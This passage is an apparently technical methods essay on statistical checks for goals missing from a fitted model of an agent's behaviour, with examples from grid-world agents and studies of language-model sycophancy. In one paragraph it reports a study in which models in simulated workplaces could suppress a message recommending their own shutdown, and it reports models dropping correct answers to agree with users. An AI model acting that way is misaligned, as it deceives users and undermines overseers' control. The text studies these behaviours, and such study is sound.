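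The third type of grid had two shortest paths, one with a useless key on it. Its matched control had no key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same path when the key was absent. If it took that path half the time, the key raised the share by about 2.5 standard errors. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

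The results suggest that the key attracted the agent, which the few-steps model doesn't account for, but they don't show that the agent has a goal of getting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also contained an instruction, marked as important, to pick up the key before opening a door, and an agent that skimmed the grid might have followed that instruction.

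### Irrelevant keywords and an uncertain reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also makes changes that should not matter, by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts. But it mainly measures the analyst's uncertainty, not a change in the agent's goal.

The researchers started with pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from an ordinary language model and one from a version trained to be less toxic. From these pairs, they inferred the reward that the second model seemed to optimize. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of its text, and Bayesian inference gives a probability distribution over the weights. When plausible weights give an answer very different rewards, its inferred reward has high variance.

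Answers to prompts with inserted keywords had higher variance than ordinary answers. Bou and colleagues used the AUC to test how well a measure separates the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer to a prompt with inserted keywords scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary answer. A measure that cannot separate the two has an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
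| Variance of the inferred reward | 0.86–0.88 |
| Average inferred reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Toxicity of the answer | 0.55–0.58 |

The high AUC in the first row means the keywords led to answers unlike those used to infer the reward. The variance had a correlation of 0.989 with an answer's distance from the training data, and much of this correlation follows from how the variance is calculated. The features average zero over the training data, so uncertainty in a weight adds more variance the further its feature is from zero.

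The last row matters most for an invariance test because it describes what the model did. If the model's only goal is to avoid toxicity, irrelevant keywords shouldn't make its answers more toxic, and the keywords had little effect. Bou and colleagues use the variance for a different purpose, to flag unusual prompts for which an analyst shouldn't rely on the fitted reward.

### A user's opinion on a settled question

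*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to go along with what a user seems to believe. If a model's goal is to answer correctly and it already knows the answer, the user's opinion should not change its answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

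An agreement rate combines several kinds of change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates *regressive* sycophancy, where a correct answer becomes incorrect, from *progressive* sycophancy, where an incorrect answer becomes correct. These changes offset each other in average accuracy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore tests each factual question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also counts changes from a correct answer to "uncertain", since a model can give up a correct answer without agreeing with the user.

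Huang and Zhang (2026) make the most careful comparison with identical reruns in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked the model to answer again. In the control, they left out only the user's line. The control is needed because some models change their answers without any pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the longest arithmetic problems.

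The study used about 760,000 replays on eleven models. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when a user was "fairly confident" of the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user merely doubted the answer. Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 13 points more often in response to the opposite view and 22 points more often in response to doubt. Across ten models, the ranking by response to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by response to doubts. Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra changed its original answers only twice in 24,000 replays.

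Most of the large effects were on questions that were close calls for the model. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 92 percentage points more often on ten such questions, and about 18 points more often on questions where all 21 of its trial answers had agreed. Even the 18-point increase is a clear failure of invariance.

On the arithmetic problems, flip rates alone could not have distinguished how two models responded to pressure from a confident user, because flip rates don't record the direction of a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than correct ones. It usually redid the calculation, so its response fits a goal of answering correctly. Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work.

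A user's opinion can also be evidence, so a model that isn't certain of an answer has some reason to listen to a user who disagrees, even if its only goal is to answer correctly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this by attributing the same false claim to different sources. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy rate. But the user had slightly more influence than an anonymous third party, and the claim's value as evidence can't easily explain that difference.

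Shapira and colleagues then varied who would see the answer, a change that much more clearly should not matter. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that their score depended only on correctness. A model that wants the user's approval should agree more when the user will see its answer, but the user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models had understood the instructions, because they answered questions about them correctly and used them in a separate game where the best move depended on whether the user received the reply.

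This is good evidence against one unlisted goal, pleasing the user who is reading. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing that came from training for approval and no longer depends on the audience. But it does show that a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a model seeks approval. Similarly, when the few-steps agent with an incomplete map turned toward a charging point, that didn't prove it had a goal of charging.

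### Goals and disturbances

An irrelevant change can also affect behavior by making the task harder. A new object on a map might hide a road, and an extra sentence might distract a language model. The agent then makes more mistakes, although its goals haven't changed.

The simplest remedy is to put the new feature on each option in turn. Suppose the listed goals make an agent take branch A 90% of the time. The table compares an unlisted reward of 1.1 for passing a charging point with a disturbance that halves the rationality parameter.

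| Charging point | Share taking A with the unlisted reward | Share taking A with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| On branch B | 75% | 75% |
| On branch A | 96% | 75% |

With the charging point on B, the two explanations predict exactly the same result. With it on A, they predict opposite changes.

Another remedy is a *sham change*, which alters the situation by the same amount but adds nothing that an agent could plausibly want. For a charging point, the sham might be an empty post of the same size. Suppose the agent takes the branch 45 times in 100 with nothing there, 62 times with a charging point and 50 times with the post. The relevant difference is now between 62 and 50, which is only 1.7 standard errors, so the analyst needs more journeys. In the grid world, the researchers could have replaced the key with another letter that the prompt described as an ordinary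 stone.

Huang and Zhang's experiment includes a sham of this kind. In one version, the user expresses a fairly confident opinion in the same words but agrees with the model's answer. If adding any sentence made the model change its answer more often, this one would too. But when the first answer went against the model's usual verdict, the added sentence made the answer more stable in eight of ten models.

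Arghal and colleagues included a change that should not matter when they edited the network itself. They copied the model's internal activity on one grid into its processing of another. Copying across all layers always changed the model's move when the two grids required different moves. The move stayed the same in all 144 cases where the grids required the same move, so the copying alone did not disrupt the model's choice.

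The analyst can also vary the strength of the change. At an even fork, an unlisted reward of 1.1 raises the share to 75%, and a reward of 2.2 raises it to 90%. If the change only distracts the agent, the effect should instead depend on how much of the map or prompt has changed. Distraction is therefore a poor explanation if a faster charger attracts the agent more than a slow one that looks the same.

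Graded changes don't always give a clear answer. Huang and Zhang had the user express the opposite view on the moral questions hesitantly, fairly confidently or with certainty. The table shows how much more often answers changed than in the control, in percentage points.

| Model | Hesitant | Fairly confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 |
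| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |

Sonnet 5 behaves as one would expect if it treated the user's opinion as evidence or wanted the user's approval. Haiku 4.5's behavior does not fit the simple form of either explanation.

The answer format can also cause a disturbance. When Huang and Zhang asked yes-or-no questions, pressure shifted some models toward "no" both when asked if the action was wrong and when asked if it was acceptable. The largest shift totaled 26 points across the two phrasings, so an analyst who used only one could have mistaken 13 of those points for a change of opinion.

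Checking directly that the agent's abilities are intact also helps. Shapira and colleagues did this with the questions about who would see the answer. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the agent's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the decoded one, which suggests that many mistakes came from misperception. However, the decoded mazes were rough, and some moves would have been correct in them by chance.

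A more ambitious approach is to randomize many variables at once and compare their effects. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces. Language models in these workplaces had opportunities to do things people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the model down. Six features were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model or the presence of human oversight. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. In more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, the two groups of features explained behavior about equally well.

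That result weakens strategic explanations less than it seems to, because the second group also included direct instructions, such as to act independently, and an agent with a goal of following instructions would respond to those. Changes to the date and the tag name are better shams. An analyst should infer a wish to survive only if a threat of replacement has a clearly larger effect than those changes do.

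Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against *circular analysis*. Suppose an analyst keeps rewriting a scenario with a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and finds less misbehavior. Almost any change would have reduced misbehavior, because the analyst had selected a version in which it happened to be common. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues used random combinations of the features and randomly chosen models when adjusting their scenarios.

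### Goals that depend on the same variables

An invariance test can't detect a missing goal that depends only on variables that the listed goals also use. Suppose the listed goal is to take few steps, but the agent also particularly dislikes journeys longer than 20 steps. Switching charging points on and off or repainting the signs will not affect its choices, so a 5% test will raise an alarm at most 5% of the time. If the analyst changes the length of a route, the agent will respond, but so would an agent with only the listed goal. The maze edits that changed only path length have this limitation for any candidate set that already includes a preference for short paths.

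The analyst can sometimes get around this by changing a variable without changing the comparison between options. Adding ten steps to both branches of a fork multiplies exp(−k × steps) by the same factor for each, so the few-steps model predicts no change. An agent with the extra dislike would respond if the change took only one branch past 20 steps. But this version of the test again depends on the choice rule. An agent that judges lengths in proportion would also respond, because it would care less about the difference between 20 and 22 steps than about the difference between 10 and 12.

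A longer list of goals leaves fewer irrelevant variables to test. Adding a goal of pleasing the user makes the user's opinion and the audience relevant, and adding a goal of following instructions makes much of a prompt relevant. For a language model with both goals on the list, the analyst may be able to vary little except details such as the date or the name of a tag, and few missing goals would depend on those.

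## Comparing candidate statistics and running the chosen set

No single statistic can reveal every kind of missing goal, so an analyst needs several. But each added statistic raises the chance of a false alarm, and two that respond to the same goals are not much better than one. Before testing the real agent, the analyst can simulate agents with known goals and see which combination of statistics detects those goals.

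The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the free part of each candidate statistic with the residual recipe, and drop any statistic that the fit has almost used up.
2. Simulate agents with goals outside the candidate set, and fit the listed goals to their behavior as if each were the real agent.
3. Record how often each statistic raises an alarm for each simulated goal, including the average and the worst case.
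4. Keep a few statistics that miss different goals.
5. Fix the thresholds, and write them down before seeing the data on which the checks will run.

### Simulating agents with unlisted goals

The easiest way to get an unlisted goal is to remove a listed one. Suppose the list contains few steps, quiet streets and charging. The analyst deletes charging, simulates an agent that wants to charge as well as take few steps, fits the remaining goals to its behavior and runs every check. The analyst then restores charging and repeats the process with quiet streets deleted. In the three-route example, with few steps as the only goal left on the list and 200 simulated journeys, the residual of the count on C raises an alarm about 99% of the time, while mean journey length never does.

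This only covers goals that the analyst has already thought of. The other way is to draw random rewards over features that none of the listed goals uses, such as battery level, objects along the road or the time of day. Some of these rewards should depend on a single feature and others on many, because different statistics are good at detecting each kind. The analyst should also scale the rewards so that each changes about the same share of the agent's choices, say 5%. Otherwise the results mostly reflect how strong each goal was.

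In *auto-psych*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used both methods to test an automated system that builds models of human judgment. The task was to say which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. They removed one of four theories based on the literature and generated answers from it, then did the same with four invented "alien" theories, such as one in which long runs of the same outcome look more random. The system's final models came closer to the alien theories than to the published ones, perhaps because the alien theories were simpler. Random rewards may be easier to detect than real goals for the same reason.

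The analyst also needs simulated agents that have no missing goal. Some should follow the fitted model exactly, which gives the false-alarm rate. Others should have only the listed goals but choose differently from the model, such as by deciding fork by fork or by slipping 2% of the time. If a statistic raises an alarm for half of this second group, its alarms are poor evidence of a missing goal, however high its power. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) describes a similar trial for checks of statistical programs, in which each check runs on both good and faulty models.

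With 200 simulated data sets per goal, each estimate of power has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough for averages, but the worst case will look worse than it is because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. If a statistic had 50% power against each of 40 goals, the lowest estimate would typically be about 42%. The analyst should simulate the worst few goals again before relying on their figures.

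### An illustrative power table

The table below shows a hypothetical case in which each goal shifts each statistic by 0 to 3.5 standard deviations and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate. The last statistic compares how the agent chooses between equally long branches in heavy and light traffic.

| Statistic | Reward at a fixed place | Reward at a place that changes between runs | Stockpiling energy | Quiet streets | Average | Worst case |
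|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent stopped | 71% | 71% | 85% | 5% | 58% | 5% |
| Repeat visits | 85% | 71% | 52% | 5% | 53% | 5% |
| Surplus energy | 5% | 5% | 94% | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| Choices by traffic | 5% | 5% | 5% | 71% | 21% | 5% |

The worst case is 5% for all four statistics, so it can't help the analyst choose one, but it is useful for comparing sets. The next table gives the probability that at least one statistic in a set raises an alarm, if the statistics are independent and share a total false-alarm rate of about 5%.

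| Set | Fixed place | Changing place | Stockpiling | Quiet streets | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and repeat visits | 91% | 84% | 87% | 5% | 67% | 5% |
| Stops and choices by traffic | 61% | 61% | 78% | 61% | 65% | 61% |
| All four | 85% | 76% | 97% | 52% | 77% | 52% |

Choosing by average power alone would select stops and repeat visits, a pair that would almost never detect an agent that prefers quiet streets. Those two have the highest individual averages, and their average as a pair is slightly higher than that of stops and choices by traffic. The traffic statistic has the lowest average of the four, but adding it to stops raises worst-case power from 5% to 61%.

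Statistics about places average higher mainly because three of the four simulated goals involve places. If the analyst had simulated three preferences for types of street and one reward at a place, the ranking would have been different. Stops and repeat visits also tend to occur together, so the real power of that pair would be lower than it appears in the table.

Running all four is a reasonable alternative here, since it has the best average and a worst case of 52%. Including every statistic reduces each one's power more when the list is longer. A statistic with 71% power by itself has only 30% as one of 20 that share a single overall false-alarm rate. A simple way to choose a set is to start with the statistic that has the best average, then keep adding whichever one detects the most goals the set still misses, and stop when an addition lowers the worst case.

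A high average detection rate can hide a type of fault that a check usually misses. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an automated check on 200 faulty statistical programs covering 14 types of fault. When the check could compare each program with a correct one, it caught 88% of the faults overall, but only 26% of the programs with the wrong formula linking the inputs to the outcome, because these often still matched the mean and spread of the data.

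The analyst should recompute the table after adding a goal to the candidate set. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, argues that expanding a model tends to reduce the power of its predictive checks, though this may not always hold because his argument rests on mathematical bounds that may be loose. In goal models, power can fall because every new goal adds features that the fit has to match, which can only reduce the free part of the other statistics.

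### What simulated goals cannot vouch for

High power in the table means that the set would catch goals like the simulated ones. The analyst can only draw random rewards over recorded features. If nobody logged where the cameras are, no simulated agent will avoid cameras, and the table won't show that the chosen statistics would miss an agent that avoids them.

The analyst should also copy the real starting conditions into the simulation. If the simulated batteries run down but the real agent always started with a full battery, the table will overstate the power to detect a goal of charging when the battery is low.

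Power also depends on the assumed choice rule and the strength of the goal. An analyst can repeat the table with a second rule and with rewards half as large, and report the range of power. But Janssen's theorem implies that the chosen set will detect some weak goals hardly more often than chance, and simulating more agents won't change that.

### The posterior predictive null check

The analyst can also screen statistics using only the listed goals. If two goal models predict the same distribution for a statistic, that statistic can't tell them apart. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, introduced a check for this. It takes data simulated from one fitted model and asks whether they would pass another model's check. For models A and B fitted to the same data, and a statistic d designed for checking A,

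PPN = D(distribution of d under A, distribution of d under B),

where D measures how different two distributions are. Moran and colleagues suggest a symmetrized version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or simply plotting the two distributions together.

In the main example, the data are points in three clusters, and the candidate models have one, two, three or four clusters. All four models pass their own holdout checks. Even the one-cluster model passes, because it can spread its single cluster over all the points. But data simulated from the one-cluster and two-cluster models fail the three-cluster model's check. Data simulated from the three-cluster model pass the four-cluster model's check, so the fourth cluster adds nothing that the statistic can measure.

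The check was meant to compare models, but an analyst can also use it to compare statistics. Suppose the analyst fits two models to the 200 journeys, one with few steps as the only goal and one that adds charging. The table shows how often behavior simulated from the second model would fail the first model's check at the 5% level.

| Statistic | Simulated data sets that fail |
|---|---|
| Mean journey length | 5% |
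| Count on C | 78% |
| Residual of the count on C | 97% |

Mean journey length can't separate even two known goals, so there is little reason to expect it to detect an unknown one. The screen takes little extra work because the analyst has already fitted both models.

The screen is fair only to statistics that at least one listed goal should affect, so it shouldn't be applied to invariance tests. Under every listed goal, an irrelevant change should have no effect. The screen would reject invariance tests because of this agreement, even though the agreement is what makes them useful.

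### Classifiers and kernels

An analyst can also let a program learn the statistic. In a *classifier two-sample test*, the analyst trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's real runs from simulated ones, then measures its accuracy on runs it wasn't trained on. If the goal model is right, that accuracy should be no better than chance.

A *kernel two-sample test* needs no training. The analyst chooses a function, called a kernel, that measures how similar two runs are, and computes

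average similarity between real runs + average similarity between simulated runs − 2 × average similarity between real and simulated runs.

This statistic is close to zero if the real and simulated runs come from the same distribution. The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If the kernel compares only the shapes of two paths, the test will not detect long stops.

These tests can find patterns that nobody thought of. A classifier given both the battery level and the branch taken could learn that the agent turns toward charging points when its battery is low. But these tests have less power than a simple statistic in cases where the simple statistic would have worked. Suppose the analyst trains a classifier on half of the 200 journeys and tests it on the other 100, together with 100 simulated ones. The best possible classifier labels C as real and B as simulated, and labels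 A at random. Its expected accuracy is 55%, which is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. With 100 journeys, the residual of the count on C would average 3.2 standard deviations. Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels would recover some of the lost power.

Learned statistics can also raise false alarms because the fitted parameters are never exactly right. Suppose the analyst fits the goals to half of the runs, then compares the other half with very many runs simulated from that fit. For a statistic that the fit matches completely, a nominal 5% test would raise false alarms about 17% of the time even if the goal model were true, and a classifier may well learn such a statistic. The analyst can correct this by recalibrating the test on data sets simulated from the fitted model, repeating both the fitting and the training on each.

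When a hand-made statistic raises an alarm, the analyst knows which behavior is unusual, such as too many journeys on C. A classifier's alarm shows only that the real and simulated runs differ in some way. The cause could be a missing goal, but it could also be that the simulated agent never pauses or that the real positions contain sensor noise. Classifiers are good at finding such differences, so the analyst has to work out which difference the classifier found before treating its alarm as evidence about goals. The most useful result may be an idea for a hand-made statistic, which the analyst can test on new runs.

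### Statistics written by language models

Language models can write test statistics that people can read. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a data set and the code of a statistical model, and asked it to write test statistics as short Python functions. CriticAL then ran an ordinary predictive check with each function and corrected the p-values for the number of checks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the functions without seeing the data or the statistical model's predictions, so it could not tailor them to chance patterns.

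One example used radon levels in houses, with a model that left out which floor each measurement came from. Of 20 criticisms, five were significant at the 1% level, and four of these correctly pointed to floor as the missing variable. The program often proposed statistics that split the data by some input, such as the difference in spread between basements and other floors. Separating low-battery choices from the rest applies the same idea.

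Li and colleagues also measured detection and false-alarm rates. They simulated data from known distributions and paired each dataset with either the right model or a deliberately flawed one, such as a normal model for heavy-tailed data. With 24 proposed statistics per trial, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, the detection rate was higher than with the mean and variance, a standard pair of statistics. They report the detection rates as a curve and don't give a single number.

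Xu and colleagues do report detection rates, but for fixed statistics that no language model had tailored to the problem. Without a correct program for comparison, their combination of predictive checks and other diagnostics caught 62% of faulty programs with a 2% false-alarm rate. Adding an automated search through a small library of standard models raised detection to 78% at the same false-alarm rate. That improvement is a good reason to try plausible extra goals as well as run checks. An analyst checking for an unlisted goal has no correct model to compare with, so the 88% figure doesn't apply.

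Prystawski and colleagues' system builds on CriticAL. A language model proposes eight statistics at a time, and a second one uses those with p-values below 0.05 to suggest better models. If the eight checks were independent and exactly calibrated, at least one would raise a false alarm 34% of the time. That rate is tolerable in a search because the system then tests the suggested models, but it would be too high for a final verdict. The study reports how close the final models came to the truth, but not how often the checks detected a flaw.

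In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives the residuals of the current models and proposes new formulas directly, without using test statistics. A separate program then fits and weighs the formulas.

None of these studies planted a goal in an agent and checked whether a machine-written statistic found it, so they give only indirect evidence about missing goals. A language model may also be better at choosing from a list than at noticing that the list is incomplete. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked models to measure a material's thermal properties using a simulator that sometimes lacked part of the real physics. Most models picked the right simulator when it was available but often failed to recognize when none was right, although only three tasks tested this.

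When the simulator was missing some physics, Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing effect in 35% of runs at its default setting, GPT-6 Astra in 66% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 89%. Heat loss through the sides of the sample was much harder to identify. Astra named it once in 33 runs and Opus never did. The best current AI models are useful for suggesting what a goal model lacks, but their success depends on the type of flaw as much as the success of hand-made statistics does. An analyst should therefore include machine-written statistics in the same power table as all the others.

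### Controlling false alarms

If an analyst runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level on a correct goal model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of checks.

*Holm's correction* gives the same protection and is never less powerful. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/m, where m is the number of checks. If it is below that threshold, the next is compared with 5%/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. For four checks:

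| p-value | Holm's threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.014 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.400 | Not compared | No |

Bonferroni would have allowed only the first alarm, while applying no correction would have allowed three, since three of the p-values are below 0.05. To see why Holm's correction works, suppose the model is right about m₀ of the statistics. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m₀ checks remain, so the threshold is at most 5%/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below this threshold is at most 5%, even if the checks are correlated.

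The smallest p-value is compared with the same threshold under both corrections, so Holm's doesn't make a first alarm more likely. Holm's correction does help the analyst identify which other statistics the model fails to reproduce. If the statistics are strongly correlated, the analyst can get a better threshold for the first alarm by simulation. The analyst computes every statistic in the set on many data sets simulated from the fitted model, records the smallest p-value for each data set, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these fall below.

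Small thresholds also require more simulations. With 20 checks, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025. If the analyst runs only 1,000 simulations, an alarm depends on whether one or two simulated values exceed the observed one, so 10,000 would be safer.

These corrections work only if the analyst knows how many statistics were tried. A person who looks through plots of the agent's behavior for anything odd has tried an unknown number, and so has a language model that reads the transcripts. The solution is to search for statistics in one part of the data and test them in another.

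In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behavior of other models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They retested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. With several common, uncorrected search methods, they estimated that at least 40% of the reported patterns were false. When they set aside half of the queries for testing and applied a correction, this share fell to about their 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

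Madras and colleagues note that power in the usual sense is undefined for such a search because nobody can list all the true patterns, so they count true discoveries instead. An analyst looking for unlisted goals has the same problem, which is why the power table has to use simulated goals.

If the list of statistics is fixed in advance, it is better to test them all on the full data and correct for the length of the list than to split the data. Suppose a missing goal shifts one of 24 independent statistics by 3.24 standard deviations. Testing all 24 on the full data with a Bonferroni correction detects that shift 56% of the time. If the analyst instead picks the most extreme statistic in one half of the data and tests only that one in the other half, they will pick the right statistic about 53% of the time. The test will then detect the shift 63% of the time, so the overall success rate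 is about 33%.

Some analysts will want to keep adding checks until they are convinced. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows this by converting each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the model is right, and multiplying the e-values together. One conversion is e = 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 gives 5 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The analyst may raise an alarm as soon as the product reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the model is right. Two checks with p = 0.01 are enough, but a single check would need a p-value of about 0.0006 or less.

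The method has conditions that are easy to break. Each check has to run on data that wasn't used to design it, and it has to test something the model implies. A model of route choices, for example, implies nothing about pauses, so unexpected pauses wouldn't count against it.

### Splitting by run or environment

The steps of a single run are not independent, so the analyst should assign each whole run to one half of the data or the other, just as a shuffling test of dwell time shuffles whole runs. Suppose the agent stops in a corner for a long time by chance. If the analyst divided the steps of that stop at random between the two halves, the search would find an attraction to the corner and the test would appear to confirm it, because both would be using the same stop.

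If several runs take place in the same maze, the analyst should split by maze. A confusing junction can send the agent the wrong way in every run through it, so splitting by run would again put the same cause in both halves. The only drawback is that there may be few mazes to divide.

Dependence also makes standard errors too small when they are calculated as if steps were independent. If any two steps in a run have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over runs of m steps is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent steps. With 100 steps per run and a correlation of only 0.04, as for the agent drawn to a side that varied between runs, this factor is about 5. The analyst can avoid this error by computing one number per run and treating the runs as the observations.

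After making the split, the analyst records the code for each statistic, the regression coefficients for the residuals, the thresholds, the correction and any rule for leaving out runs. Weston and colleagues froze their test tasks with checksums before any model saw them, so that any later change could be detected. An analyst can do the same with the test runs. Thresholds chosen on one part of the data can work well on the rest. When Xu and colleagues chose a threshold on half of their programs, it caught 80% of the faults in the other half with 1% false alarms.

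### Reporting an alarm

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns against quoting how many errors an automated auditor catches without also giving its false-positive rate and how the task was framed. Likewise, an alarm from a goal check should be reported with the statistic that triggered it, the corrected threshold, the simulated goals that statistic had power to detect, and the other causes that remain possible.

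Suppose the residual of the count on C was one of four planned statistics for the 200 journeys. The analyst could report that the count was 4.5 standard deviations above the few-steps model's prediction, compared with a threshold of 2.5 after correcting for four tests. In simulations, this statistic had 98% power against a charging reward of 1.1.

The report should also include the result under another plausible choice rule. Suppose C branches off first and the agent chooses at each fork separately. If it cares only about steps, it should take the longer option equally often at both forks, since that option is two steps longer each time. The real agent took it 60 times in 200 at the first fork and 20 times in 140 at the second. These rates differ by 3.4 standard deviations, so neither rule can explain the agent's preference for C by step count alone.

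The agent may be choosing C for a reason other than charging. It may like the view on C, have a map that makes B look longer than it is, or be in the habit of using C. The report should name these possibilities and a test that would help distinguish them, such as switching off the charging point.

### Reporting a silence

A report of no alarm needs at least as much detail as a report of an alarm, because readers tend to take it as a sign that no goal is missing. Suppose the analyst in the illustrative table runs two statistics, stops and choices by traffic, and neither raises an alarm. The report should give the power, which was at least 61% against each of the four kinds of simulated goal, along with the strength of the simulated rewards and the features they used. It should also list the statistics the analyst considered and dropped, since a reader may care about a goal that only those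 would have detected.

Which statistics are checked matters more than how many pass. A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the agent has a preference for quiet streets as strong as the simulated one. That estimate should fall to about 9% if stops and choices by traffic both pass, but stay at 20% if stops and repeat visits both pass.
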